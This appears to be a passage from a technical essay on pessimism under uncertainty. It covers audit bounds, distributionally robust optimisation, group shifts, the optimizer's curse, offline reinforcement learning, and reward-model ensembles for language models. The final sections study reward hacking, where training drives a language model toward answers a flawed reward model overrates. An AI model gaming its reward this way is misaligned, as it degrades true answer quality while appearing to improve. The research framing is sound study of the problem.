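With 4,000 cases in all, the exact bound lets the system act if the auditors find at most three further errors. If the true rate is 0.001, the chance of this is about 65%. If it is 0.004, the chance is about 0.2%. So the larger audit makes the system much more likely to act when it should, with very little risk that it will act when it shouldn't. The designer has to fix the number of cases in advance, because if she kept auditing until the bound fell below 2.5, its confidence level would no longer be 95%.

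A Bayesian can also calculate what the extra 3,000 audits are worth. Given the designer's uniform prior and the first audit, the auditors have about a 24% chance of finding nine or more further errors, in which case she would switch to the expert. Being able to switch reduces her expected cost by about 0.30 per future case. If each audit costs as much as a referral, the 3,000 audits cost 7,500, so they are worth buying if the system will handle more than about 25,000 future cases.

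A maxmin designer wouldn't buy further audits, even though she needs the information more than the Bayesian does. Her set of possible error rates includes 0.0047, and at that rate any plan that sometimes lets the system act costs more than always calling the expert. The plan with the best worst case is therefore to call him whatever the auditors find, so their results are worthless to her. If someone gave her the results anyway and she recalculated her bound, she would let the system act after four errors in 4,000.

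More audits at the same error rate don't help a designer who uses CVaR at the 10% level either, because her figure for acting alone stays at 10.

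## Pessimism about unrepresentative data

The designer can't learn whether next month's cases will be different by auditing more of last month's, so her doubt doesn't shrink as her sample grows. An ambiguity set that never shrinks therefore makes more sense here than it did when her only problem was a small sample, where it looked like plain risk aversion. The case for lasting pessimism is strongest when the data may be unrepresentative in this way.

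The designer still has to decide which changes to guard against. The software library in *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) implements 14 formulations of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and 79 methods built on them. Many of these methods use variability within the available data as a proxy for future changes, as *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) explains. The same paper acknowledges that DRO has no general guarantee of doing better than empirical risk minimisation if the actual shift isn't the worst case.

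### How far the error rate can move

Suppose the designer allows every distribution within a radius of 0.01 of her audit. If p is the new error rate and q = 0.001 is the observed one, three common ways to measure the distance are:

- **Relative entropy:** p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))
- **Chi-squared:** (p − q)²/(q(1 − q))
- **Total variation:** |p − q|

Setting each of these to 0.01 gives the worst-case error rate. The last column repeats the calculation for an audit that found no errors.

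| Distance | Worst-case rate, one error in 1,000 | Worst-case rate, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.008 | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.004 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Relative entropy and chi-squared only let the opponent multiply the weight of each outcome, so a kind of error that never occurred in the audit stays impossible, however large the radius. Total variation limits how much probability the opponent can move, and he can move it to any outcome the designer has listed. (Van Parys and colleagues' reversed relative entropy also allows this, and gives an unseen error a rate of about 0.010.)

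With a Wasserstein set, the distance over which the opponent moves probability also counts against the radius. Moving 1% of the probability by 2 units uses as much of the radius as moving 2% by 1 unit. Suppose every case the system handles well is a distance d from the nearest case on which it would fail. The worst-case error rate is then 0.001 + 0.01/d, or 0.011 if d is 1 and 0.002 if d is 10. If the audit found no errors, the rate is 0.01/d.

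This lets the designer allow for failures nobody has seen, if they resemble cases she has. But her answer now depends on how she measures resemblance, and she can't work out the right measure from an error rate. To search for such failures during training by altering known cases, she also has to know the right answers for the altered versions. If a small change to a healthy patient's scan adds signs of disease, a system that changes its diagnosis hasn't failed.

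### Equal and unequal costs

Relative entropy and chi-squared are both f-divergences, a family of distances that lets the opponent reweight examples individually. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* proves that, when all errors count equally, DRO with these distances ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary training. With relative entropy and a radius of 0.01, observed error rates of 0.001 and 0.002 become worst-case rates of about 0.008 and 0.011, so the better system still ranks higher. A large enough radius would raise both worst-case rates to 100%, and the two systems would then get the same score.

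For the smoother losses used in training, and models with a single numerical output, the paper proves that any solution DRO converges to is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives more influence to examples the model handles badly. With relative entropy, the extra influence is proportional to exp(loss/γ), where γ depends on the radius and the data. At γ = 1, the factor for an example with a loss of 3 is about seven times that for one with a loss of 1. So a designer who wanted protection against new data ends up fitting the old data with a different loss, and the model becomes more sensitive to mislabelled examples.

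The paper's experiments used simple linear models on eight datasets. On fresh data from the same source, f-divergence DRO made more errors than ordinary training on all eight. When an opponent could change the proportions of the classes, it still did worse on five.

The ranking result no longer holds when costs differ, as the designer's do. Suppose again that 90% of cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.0001, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 0.0091. To compare the distances fairly, the table sets each radius so that acting alone on every case has the same worst-case cost:

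| Ambiguity set | Act alone on every case | Refer only the hard cases | Refer every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average cost) | 1.0 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.051 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Relative entropy, radius 0.01 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Total variation, radius 0.0072 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Pessimism now changes the ranking. By average cost, referring only the hard cases is best and referring everything is worst. Under relative entropy and total variation, referring everything is best, and under chi-squared it almost exactly ties with referring only the hard cases.

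The distances give different results for the middle policy because it rarely fails. An opponent who can only multiply a small error rate can't raise it very far, whereas under total variation he adds the same amount to every rate, however small. The designer would have to know which of these better matches her doubts. If she expects last month's failures to become more common, multiplying the error rates makes sense. If she fears new kinds of failure, the system's good record on easy cases should reassure her much less.

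### Shifts between known groups

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* recommends giving the opponent less freedom. The designer divides the training data into groups, such as the places or months the cases came from, and the opponent can change only the proportions of the groups. Restricted this way, DRO did better than ordinary training against such changes on seven of eight datasets and about equally well on the other. The test favours DRO, because it used the same kind of change that DRO was trained for. On unshifted data, DRO made more errors than ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets.

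Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied a version called group DRO to large neural networks. Their set contains every mixture of the groups. Since the expected loss of a mixture is an average of the groups' expected losses, the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest expected loss of any group.

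In the running example, acting alone on every case has an expected cost of 0.1 in the easy group and 9.1 in the hard group, so its worst-case cost is 9.1. Referring only the hard cases and referring every case both have a worst-case cost of 2.5. Group DRO therefore rates these two policies equally, although referring every case has seven times the average cost of referring only the hard ones.

A limit on the proportions breaks the tie. If hard cases can make up at most 30% of the total, acting alone costs at most 2.8, referring everything costs 2.5, and referring only the hard cases costs at most 0.82. Raising the share of hard cases from 10% to 30% is a large shift, with a chi-squared distance of about 0.44, more than eight times the radius in the table. The worst-case costs are still much lower than the table's, because the opponent can't pick out the individual cases on which the system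 fails.

Groups can therefore make it practical to be pessimistic about large shifts, but only if the designer chooses the right ones. *RobustDebias* (2026), for example, divides a language model's training text into groups such as sentences with gendered language and sentences with religious terms. No mixture of the designer's two groups includes a month in which the hard cases become harder or a third kind of case appears.

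### Group DRO in practice

Sagawa and colleagues tested tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In their Waterbirds photographs, most waterbirds are shown on water and most landbirds on land. A network can do well on average by using the background, but then fails on waterbirds on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Another task was recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), where few blond people are men. The third was judging whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI), where words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

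At first, group DRO brought no improvement on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rarest group, so the opponent had no training errors to emphasise. The errors appeared only on new examples, which is the problem of unseen errors again. Giving the rare group more weight doesn't solve it.

Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit by penalising large network weights or stopping training early. With a strong penalty, accuracy in CelebA's worst group was 86.7% under group DRO and 37.8% under ordinary training. Because small groups are more prone to overfitting, they also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This raised worst-group accuracy in Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The adjusted method combines pessimism about the mix of groups with pessimism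 about small samples.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether the worst case was necessary. They discarded examples at random until all groups were the same size and then trained as usual. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the worst group, after each team had tuned its methods:

| Study and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
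|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues: ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Giving rare groups more weight | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues: ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Equal-sized groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

On a fourth task, detecting toxic comments, training on equal-sized groups scored 71.8% and group DRO 69.9%. Group DRO had the higher average across the four tasks, 80.5% to 78.8%, but only because of its large lead on MultiNLI. Ordinary training also did far better than it had for Sagawa and colleagues, probably because the two teams searched for training settings differently.

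Balancing groups does not require ambiguity aversion, because it minimises expected loss under a single distribution in which all groups are equally common. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when losses are convex, group DRO's solution also minimises the average loss under some mixture of the groups. This can fail for neural networks. In their example with two data points, group DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while the best solution for any fixed weighting has a worst-case loss of 1.0. MultiNLI may be a practical example of this failure, though Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the particular misleading clue in that dataset is the explanation.

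Knowing the groups helped most in choosing among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO lost 14.9 points on the worst group, about twice its lead over ordinary training. So a designer who knows which groups matter can get much of the benefit by checking accuracy on each one before choosing a model, whatever objective she trained it with.

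### Shifts in the cases and shifts in the answers

The benchmarks above change how common each group is. In many real shifts, the relation between a case and its correct answer changes too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied tabular data on subjects such as income and traffic accidents, mostly by training models on data from one place and testing them on data from another. In 87% of the 169 shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, over half of the drop came from a change in the relation between cases and answers rather than in the mix of cases.

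One study compared 22 methods on seven selected shifts, with over 86,000 settings. DRO's results varied a lot with its settings, and no ranking of the methods held across the shifts. Boosted decision trees, an ordinary method, were competitive but also lost accuracy.

One of their examples suggests that adding a missing variable can be a better response than pessimism. A model trained to predict whether Californians earned over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When the researchers added a variable for how well each person speaks English, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Training for the worst case over the original variables could have made the model more cautious, but it couldn't have supplied this information.

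Later results on tabular data also suggest that ordinary accuracy matters. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) concludes that better accuracy on familiar data is likely to improve accuracy after a shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests ordinary methods moved between three US states. A simple neural network was 77.2% accurate on average and 62.6% in the worst group. TabICL, a newer model pretrained for tables, reached 78.3% and 64.5%. TabICL was about two points more accurate in the worst group, but that group still trailed the average by about 14 points.

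Researchers have since used group DRO to train language models. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematical problems by how often the model currently solved them and gave more weight to groups with high losses. They trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. These models solved a problem in at least one of eight attempts 9% to 13% more often, in relative terms, than models trained with a standard method that treats all problems alike.

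Panaganti and colleagues show that their objective is a soft version of optimizing for the worst group. Like multiplier preferences, it uses the logarithm of an average of exponentials. But the gain isn't evidence for distrusting the data, because the groups reflect what the model still has to learn, not how future problems might differ. Panaganti and colleagues themselves describe the effect as a curriculum. Another method in the same paper gave hard problems more attempts without reweighting them, and it improved the results about as much.

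### Choosing the set from evidence

A designer who fears a shift has to choose a radius without having seen the shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound how much a trained system's expected loss in its new environment can exceed the lowest achievable. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, and L the maximum rate at which the loss changes with distance. For ordinary training, the shift contributes LD to the bound. DRO with radius r reduces this to L(D − r), or to zero if r exceeds D, but adds a penalty that grows with r. Increasing the radius therefore covers more of the shift but can make the system needlessly cautious.

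The designer can't use the formula to set the radius because she doesn't know D. Li and colleagues say that it is hard to set the radius in a principled way without any information about the shift. If she knows roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction, their analysis favours DRO.

If she knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, a different method called robust satisficing can do better. She names an acceptable expected cost τ and looks for the policy with the smallest k such that, for every distribution,

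expected cost ≤ τ + k × distance from the reference.

The multiplier criterion gives a similar guarantee, but she fixes the slope θ and the method finds the starting level. In the running example, calling the expert costs 2.5 under every distribution, so it meets any τ of at least 2.5 with a slope of zero. Acting alone has a slope of nearly 1,000 under total variation. She therefore calls the expert exactly when she can accept a cost of 2.5. A tolerable cost may be easier to name than a radius, but it has little to do with how far she can trust the data.

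Li and colleagues compared the methods on a stocking problem in which demand rises by an uncertain amount. Robust satisficing had lower total costs when the planner greatly underestimated the rise and early orders were cheap. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and its costs were higher when the planner overestimated the rise. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to discourage confident mistakes in medical diagnosis. In a simulated workflow shared by people and an AI system, its models had lower average operating costs than models trained in the ordinary way.

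If the designer has audits from several sources, she could also use the differences between them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes an objective that minimises a chosen quantile of the losses across sources rather than the highest loss. With audits from 20 hospitals, for example, she could aim for a low loss at 19 of them and ignore the worst. If next month's hospital will resemble the 20 she knows, this gives her a reason to choose a particular degree of pessimism.

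Other researchers use data to decide what the set should contain. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, start from contamination, in which a fraction ε of future cases can come from any distribution at all. The worst-case cost is then

(1 − ε) × average cost + ε × highest possible cost.

If costs have no upper limit, the worst-case cost is infinite for every ε above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate a region that contains most of the data, restrict the contamination to that region, and separately bound the cost of everything outside it. They report better results on new data than with standard DRO on inventory, house-price and text-classification problems.

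The region is hard to calibrate for rare catastrophes. Their method certifies, with a chosen confidence, that at most a fraction γ of cases lie outside the region. With m calibration cases and 95% confidence, the smallest γ it can certify is √(log(40)/(2m)). For 1,000 cases that is 4.3%, over forty times the designer's observed error rate, so every catastrophe could lie outside the region. She would need about 1.8 million cases to certify 0.1%. With fewer, her protection against catastrophes could depend on the separate bound, which requires an assumption about how extreme the cases outside the region can be.

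The radius can also vary from one decision to the next. Löhr and colleagues' sets grow when the training data contain few similar cases. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a network to predict a Wasserstein radius from market conditions, and uses it to choose a portfolio of 20 American shares. On 515 days of test data, the portfolios performed as follows:

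| Method | Annual return | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the network's forecast | −25.2% | None |
| Equal amounts in every share | 6.9% | None |
| DRO around past returns | 4.6% | 7.9 |
| DRO around the forecast, fixed radius | 27.5% | 35.4 |
| DRO around the forecast, learned radius | 26.3% | 24.3 |

Guarding against forecast errors made an enormous difference here, though the test covered only one portfolio over about two years. Learning the radius instead of fixing it made little difference. The fixed radius earned slightly more, while the learned one did slightly better in its worst month. Guo aimed for a radius that would cover 90% of forecast errors, but the learned one covered only 76% because the training objective also rewarded smaller radii and better returns. A radius learned from past errors is also not guaranteed to be large enough in a market unlike any in the training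 data.

The designer would get her most direct evidence from the new cases. Liu and colleagues, in their study of shifts in tabular data, found that a small set of validation data from the new setting "goes a long way". Suppose she audits the first 500 cases of next month. The chance of finding at most one error is about 91% if the error rate is still 0.001, but only about 4% if it has risen to 0.01. She would learn more about the change from these 500 cases than from another million from last month, and she could send every case to the expert until the results arrive.

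### Sets that are too broad

A set broad enough to hold almost any shift can remove the differences between the designer's options, though she may want one if she has no idea what will change. With 1% contamination, the worst-case cost is 11.0 for acting alone on every case and 10.3 for referring only the hard ones. With 50%, the figures are 500.5 and 500.2. The highest possible cost is 1,000 under both policies, so it adds the same amount to each, and their average costs determine the ranking until contamination reaches 100%, when the two policies tie.

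Guo's portfolio shows a different version of the problem. The worst-case return is the forecast return minus the radius times a measure of concentration, which is lowest when every stock gets the same amount. As the radius grows, the forecasts matter less, and the investor eventually splits her money equally. An equal split ignores whatever the forecasts got right, though it may be sensible for someone who knows nothing.

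The expert has seemed safe only because the designer assumed that he costs 2.5 under every distribution. Suppose that some unfamiliar kind of case would also fool him, with the same loss of 1,000. With 1% contamination, his worst-case cost is then 12.5, compared with 11.0 for acting alone, so the worst-case rule lets the system act. Her caution therefore depended both on doubt about the future and on confidence that a shift would harm the system more than it would harm the expert.

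That confidence may well be justified, since a person can often tell that a case is strange. But someone minimising expected cost can use it too. If she thinks that 1% of next month's cases will be of a new kind, and that the system will fail on a fifth of those while the expert copes as usual, acting alone has an expected cost of about 3.0, so she calls the expert. A defender of the worst-case rule can object that "a fifth" is a guess, but so is the 1%, which the worst-case rule also needs.

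## Pessimism when the learner exploits errors in its estimates

Suppose the designer trains 100 versions of her system, audits each one and deploys the version with the lowest average cost. Suppose also that the audits are fair samples and that next month's cases will resemble last month's. The chosen version will still probably cost more than it did in its audit, because a good audit result is partly luck and the best of 100 was probably a lucky one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Because of it, even someone with no aversion to ambiguity has a reason to be sceptical of low cost estimates.

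### How much the winner disappoints

The effect occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. She picks the version with the lowest estimated cost, so its estimate is no higher than the truly best version's, and its true cost is no lower. Its estimate minus its true cost is therefore no higher than the same difference for the best version. With unbiased estimates, that difference averages zero for the best version, so the chosen version's estimate is too low on average unless she always picks the best.

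To find the size of the effect, suppose that all 100 versions are equally good and that their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The lowest of the 100 errors is as far below zero, on average, as the highest is above it. To find the average of the highest, in units of σ:

1. A single error is below x with probability Φ(x), the standard normal distribution function. All 100 are below x with probability Φ(x)¹⁰⁰.
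2. Differentiating gives the density of the highest error, 100 Φ(x)⁹⁹ φ(x), where φ is the normal density.
3. Multiplying by x and integrating gives an average of about 2.5.

The chosen option therefore looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. The effect grows slowly with the number of options. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten.

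Suppose every version has an error rate of 0.004, so that acting alone costs 4.0, and each audit covers 4,000 cases. The standard deviation of an audit's average cost is then about 1.0, and the formula predicts that the winner will appear to cost 1.5. The exact figure is about 1.7, because error counts are not quite normally distributed. The designer would let the winner act, although the expert costs only 2.5.

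An ordinary 95% upper bound wouldn't protect her. With normal errors, all 100 bounds hold with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and if any bound fails, the winner's does. To get bounds that hold for every version at once, she would have to add about 3.3 standard deviations to each estimate instead of 1.6.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best-looking one is then more often the best. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler's paper originally gave 0.22, which they corrected in 2007). Shared errors also reduce it. If the auditors had tested every version on the same 4,000 cases, an unusually easy batch would have made them all look good, and choosing among them would have added less to the error.

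### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Let m be the average true cost of the versions and τ the standard deviation of their true costs. If everything is normal, the expected true cost of a version, given its estimate, is

m + (τ²/(τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − m).

This pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when the estimate is noisy. If all the versions are equally good, τ is zero, every estimate becomes 4.0, and the designer calls the expert. If their true costs have a standard deviation of 1.0, the best of 100 will appear to cost about 0.5, and the formula raises this to 2.2. She lets the system act because 2.2 is below 2.5.

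The corrected figure is right on average even for the winner, because it is the average true cost given everything in the audits, and she used nothing else to make her choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a short proof that using corrected estimates improves choices on average, not just predictions.

Shrinkage can improve choices because it can change the order of the options. Suppose one version has an average cost of 3.0 in an audit of 40,000 cases and another has 2.0 in an audit of 1,000. With m = 4.0 and τ = 1.0, shrinkage corrects these averages to about 3.1 and 3.6, so the first version is better. Choosing by upper bounds would also select the first version.

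So someone who minimises expected cost can already correct for selection. A pessimist goes further and acts on an upper bound. The corrected estimate of 2.2 has a remaining standard deviation of about 0.7, so the 95% upper bound is 3.4, and she would call the expert. Selection doesn't justify that extra caution, because the estimate of 2.2 is already corrected for it.

Shrinkage needs a prior, and it leaves some bias if the prior is wrong. If the designer believed τ was 2.0 when it was really 1.0, she would expect the winner to cost 1.2 instead of 2.2. With 100 audits, though, she can estimate m and τ from the estimates themselves. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler also used this kind of analysis. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested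 a related method at Meta and found that it removed more bias than existing ones, even when its assumptions were badly wrong.

She could also audit the winner again on fresh cases. The second audit would have had no influence on her choice, so its estimate would be unbiased without the need for a prior.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Selection is a more serious problem in offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed set of records, such as past treatments and their outcomes. The learner can't try an action to see whether it works. Some actions may appear thousands of times and others only once. The rare actions have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to look good by luck.

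A common approach is to rank actions by an upper confidence bound on their cost, which is equivalent to a lower confidence bound on their reward. The learner adds a margin Γ(a) to the estimated cost of each action a and picks the action with the lowest total. The margins must be wide enough that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all the estimates are within their margins of the true costs simultaneously. For a single decision, the margin is roughly proportional to 1/√N(a), where N(a) is the number of records of that action.

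*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short argument for this rule. In costs, when the margins hold:

1. The true cost of the chosen action is at most its bound.
2. Its bound is at most the best action's bound, because the learner picked the lowest.
3. The best action's bound is at most its true cost plus twice its margin. Its estimate can be too high by one margin, and the learner adds another.

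The learner therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best action, however little she knows about the others. If she had picked the action with the lowest estimate instead, she could lose as much as the best action's margin plus the chosen action's, which could be large because the chosen action might have only one record.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the rule to decisions with many steps. Their method works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates an action's immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, subtracts a margin, and uses the reduced value in the estimates for the previous step. They proved that if each margin is at least as large as the error in its estimate, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the expected sum of the margins along the best policy's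 path.

Earlier theories usually assumed that the records cover every situation and action reasonably well. Jin and colleagues assumed only that the records come from the process the policy will face. If the records cover the situations the best policy reaches and the actions it takes there, gaps elsewhere do not weaken their guarantee. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also proved that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

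### Neutral and optimistic rules

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that the case for pessimism depends on how one scores the rules. They studied single decisions and rules that add α/√N(a) to each estimate. When the estimates are of costs, a positive α is pessimistic, a negative α is optimistic, and zero takes the estimates at face value. Regret is the extra expected cost compared with the best action. For any α within a wide range on either side of zero, the worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any rule can achieve.

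An example shows why. Leave the expert aside, and suppose the designer has tested one version on 40,000 cases and 99 others on 1,000 cases each. The table gives the true cost of the version that each rule would almost always choose:

| True costs | Lowest estimate | Lowest upper bound | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested version 2.0, others 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Well-tested version 4.0, others 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

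In the first row, at least one of the 99 will almost certainly have at most one error in its audit, so a bad version has the lowest estimate. Choosing by upper bound prevents this mistake. For the bounds to hold for all 100 versions at once, even a version with no errors in 1,000 audited cases gets a bound of 7.6, compared with about 2.8 for the well-tested version. In the second row, the bounds are about 5.1 for the well-tested version and 7.6 or more for the others, so the pessimist keeps the worst version because it has been tested the most.

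Shrinkage succeeds in both rows because the 99 small audits add up to 99,000 cases, which show what such versions usually cost. The pessimistic rule computes a separate bound for each version, so it doesn't use this information. Shrinkage would have less of an advantage if the 99 versions had little in common.

Since worst-case performance doesn't distinguish the rules, Xiao and colleagues looked for a rule that does nearly as well in every problem as the best rule for that problem, and proved that none exists. Any rule that does well in one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best rule in another.

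They then proposed a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides a rule's regret by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value when the best action is already known, so regret counts most when that action has many records. Up to a logarithmic factor, the pessimistic rule is optimal by this criterion, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly. In the table, the criterion gives the most weight to the first row.

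It isn't obvious that a designer should adopt this weighting. A mistake is more embarrassing when the records contained the answer, but it does no more harm. Someone minimising expected loss would weight each row by how probable she thinks it is. That may give a similar result, because the people who keep records usually also choose the actions. Doctors may have good reasons for rarely using a treatment, so a rarely used treatment with one excellent result deserves suspicion.

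Xiao and colleagues also consider a problem with ten actions, of which five, chosen at random, have plentiful records. Their upper limit on regret is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one at least 99.6% of the time. With two actions and plentiful records for one, the figure is only 50%. These figures compare upper limits rather than actual regret, but simulations showed the same trend. The result is a good argument for pessimism when there are many options, though it relies on a probability distribution over problems, as a Bayesian argument would.

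### Language models and learned rewards

Developers often train language models against a reward model learned from people's comparisons of answers. Training searches a vast number of possible answers for high scores, so it tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. Usually, the score keeps rising while the answers' true quality starts to fall.

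*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the untrained model gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. If only the third answer has this feature, with a value of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the least acceptable answer gets the highest reward.

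Training usually includes a relative-entropy penalty, with weight λ, that keeps the model close to its starting point. The trained model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/λ):

| λ | Probability of the worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no training) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

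Mild training helps because the reward correctly ranks the two common answers, but strong training shifts the model toward the rare answer on which the reward is wrong. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the harm can grow exponentially with the size of the reward error and with 1/λ.

Reward hacking can occur even when the people and the prompts stay the same, because training changes the answers. Robust preference training usually addresses a different problem. *TPO*, for example, guards against a change in the people or the prompts.

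### Reward-model ensembles

If one reward model overrates an answer, another may not. An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. In costs, with cᵢ for the cost that member i assigns to an answer, developers have combined the members in three main ways:

- **Mean:** the average of the cᵢ.
- **Worst case:** the highest cᵢ.
- **Variance-penalised:** the average of the cᵢ plus a constant times their variance.

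Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the truth. This model labelled pairs of answers, and five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, learned from the labels. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

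One set of experiments generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. If all 12,500 answers were equally good and the scoring errors were independent and normal, the highest score would be too high by about 3.9 standard deviations of the error. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors would reduce this to about 1.7 of those standard deviations.

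All three kinds of ensemble (mean, worst-case and variance-penalised) improved the final result over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two did not. Much of the benefit therefore came from having several models, and a smaller part from pessimism.

Pessimism alone was less effective when Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a relative-entropy penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, and the final result was clearly worse.

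A variance penalty can also be an approximate form of shrinkage. For an answer whose estimated cost is below the average m, shrinkage raises the estimate by (m − estimate) × σ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the variance of the error. When σ is small compared with τ, this increase is nearly proportional to σ². Among answers that look equally good, penalising variance therefore has about the same effect as a Bayesian correction. The two methods differ for answers that look worse than average, because shrinkage lowers the estimated cost of those answers and the penalty raises it. Training mostly selects answers that look good, so the difference may not matter much.

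Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. In costs, its pessimistic form is

β log E[exp(cost/β)],

where the average is over the reward model's uncertainty about a given answer. This is entropic risk again. Suppose four members assign an answer a cost of 1 and the fifth assigns 3. A very large β gives the mean, 1.4, and a β near zero gives the worst case, 3.0. At β = 1 the formula gives 1.8, while the variance-penalised approximation, the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, gives 1.7.

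Hahami and colleagues derive the formula from both Bayesian inference and distributionally robust optimisation, so, like CVaR, it can be used for more than one reason. If a developer uses it because of selection, she needs a β that roughly matches the shrinkage a Bayesian would apply. A smaller β would again need a separate justification.

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to measure uncertainty with less. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates it from a single model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds a Bayesian reward model, partly because an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single overconfident score.

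### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree. The error of member i on some answer can be written as b + eᵢ, where b is common to all the members and the eᵢ are independent with an average of zero. Averaging over more members shrinks the contribution of the eᵢ but leaves b. A penalty on the variance between members depends only on the eᵢ, so it is zero if every member overrates the answer by the same amount. Using the worst case, the lowest estimate in the ensemble, doesn't remove b either, because every estimate includes it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that training against the mean of a growing ensemble approaches the result of training against the true reward if the errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the members share errors.

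Shared errors did less harm when the designer compared versions on the same set of cases, because an easy batch raised every version's score. But a reward-model error such as overrating long answers raises some answers' scores more than others, so training can exploit it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such errors in practice. They trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, when models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's top-scoring answers.

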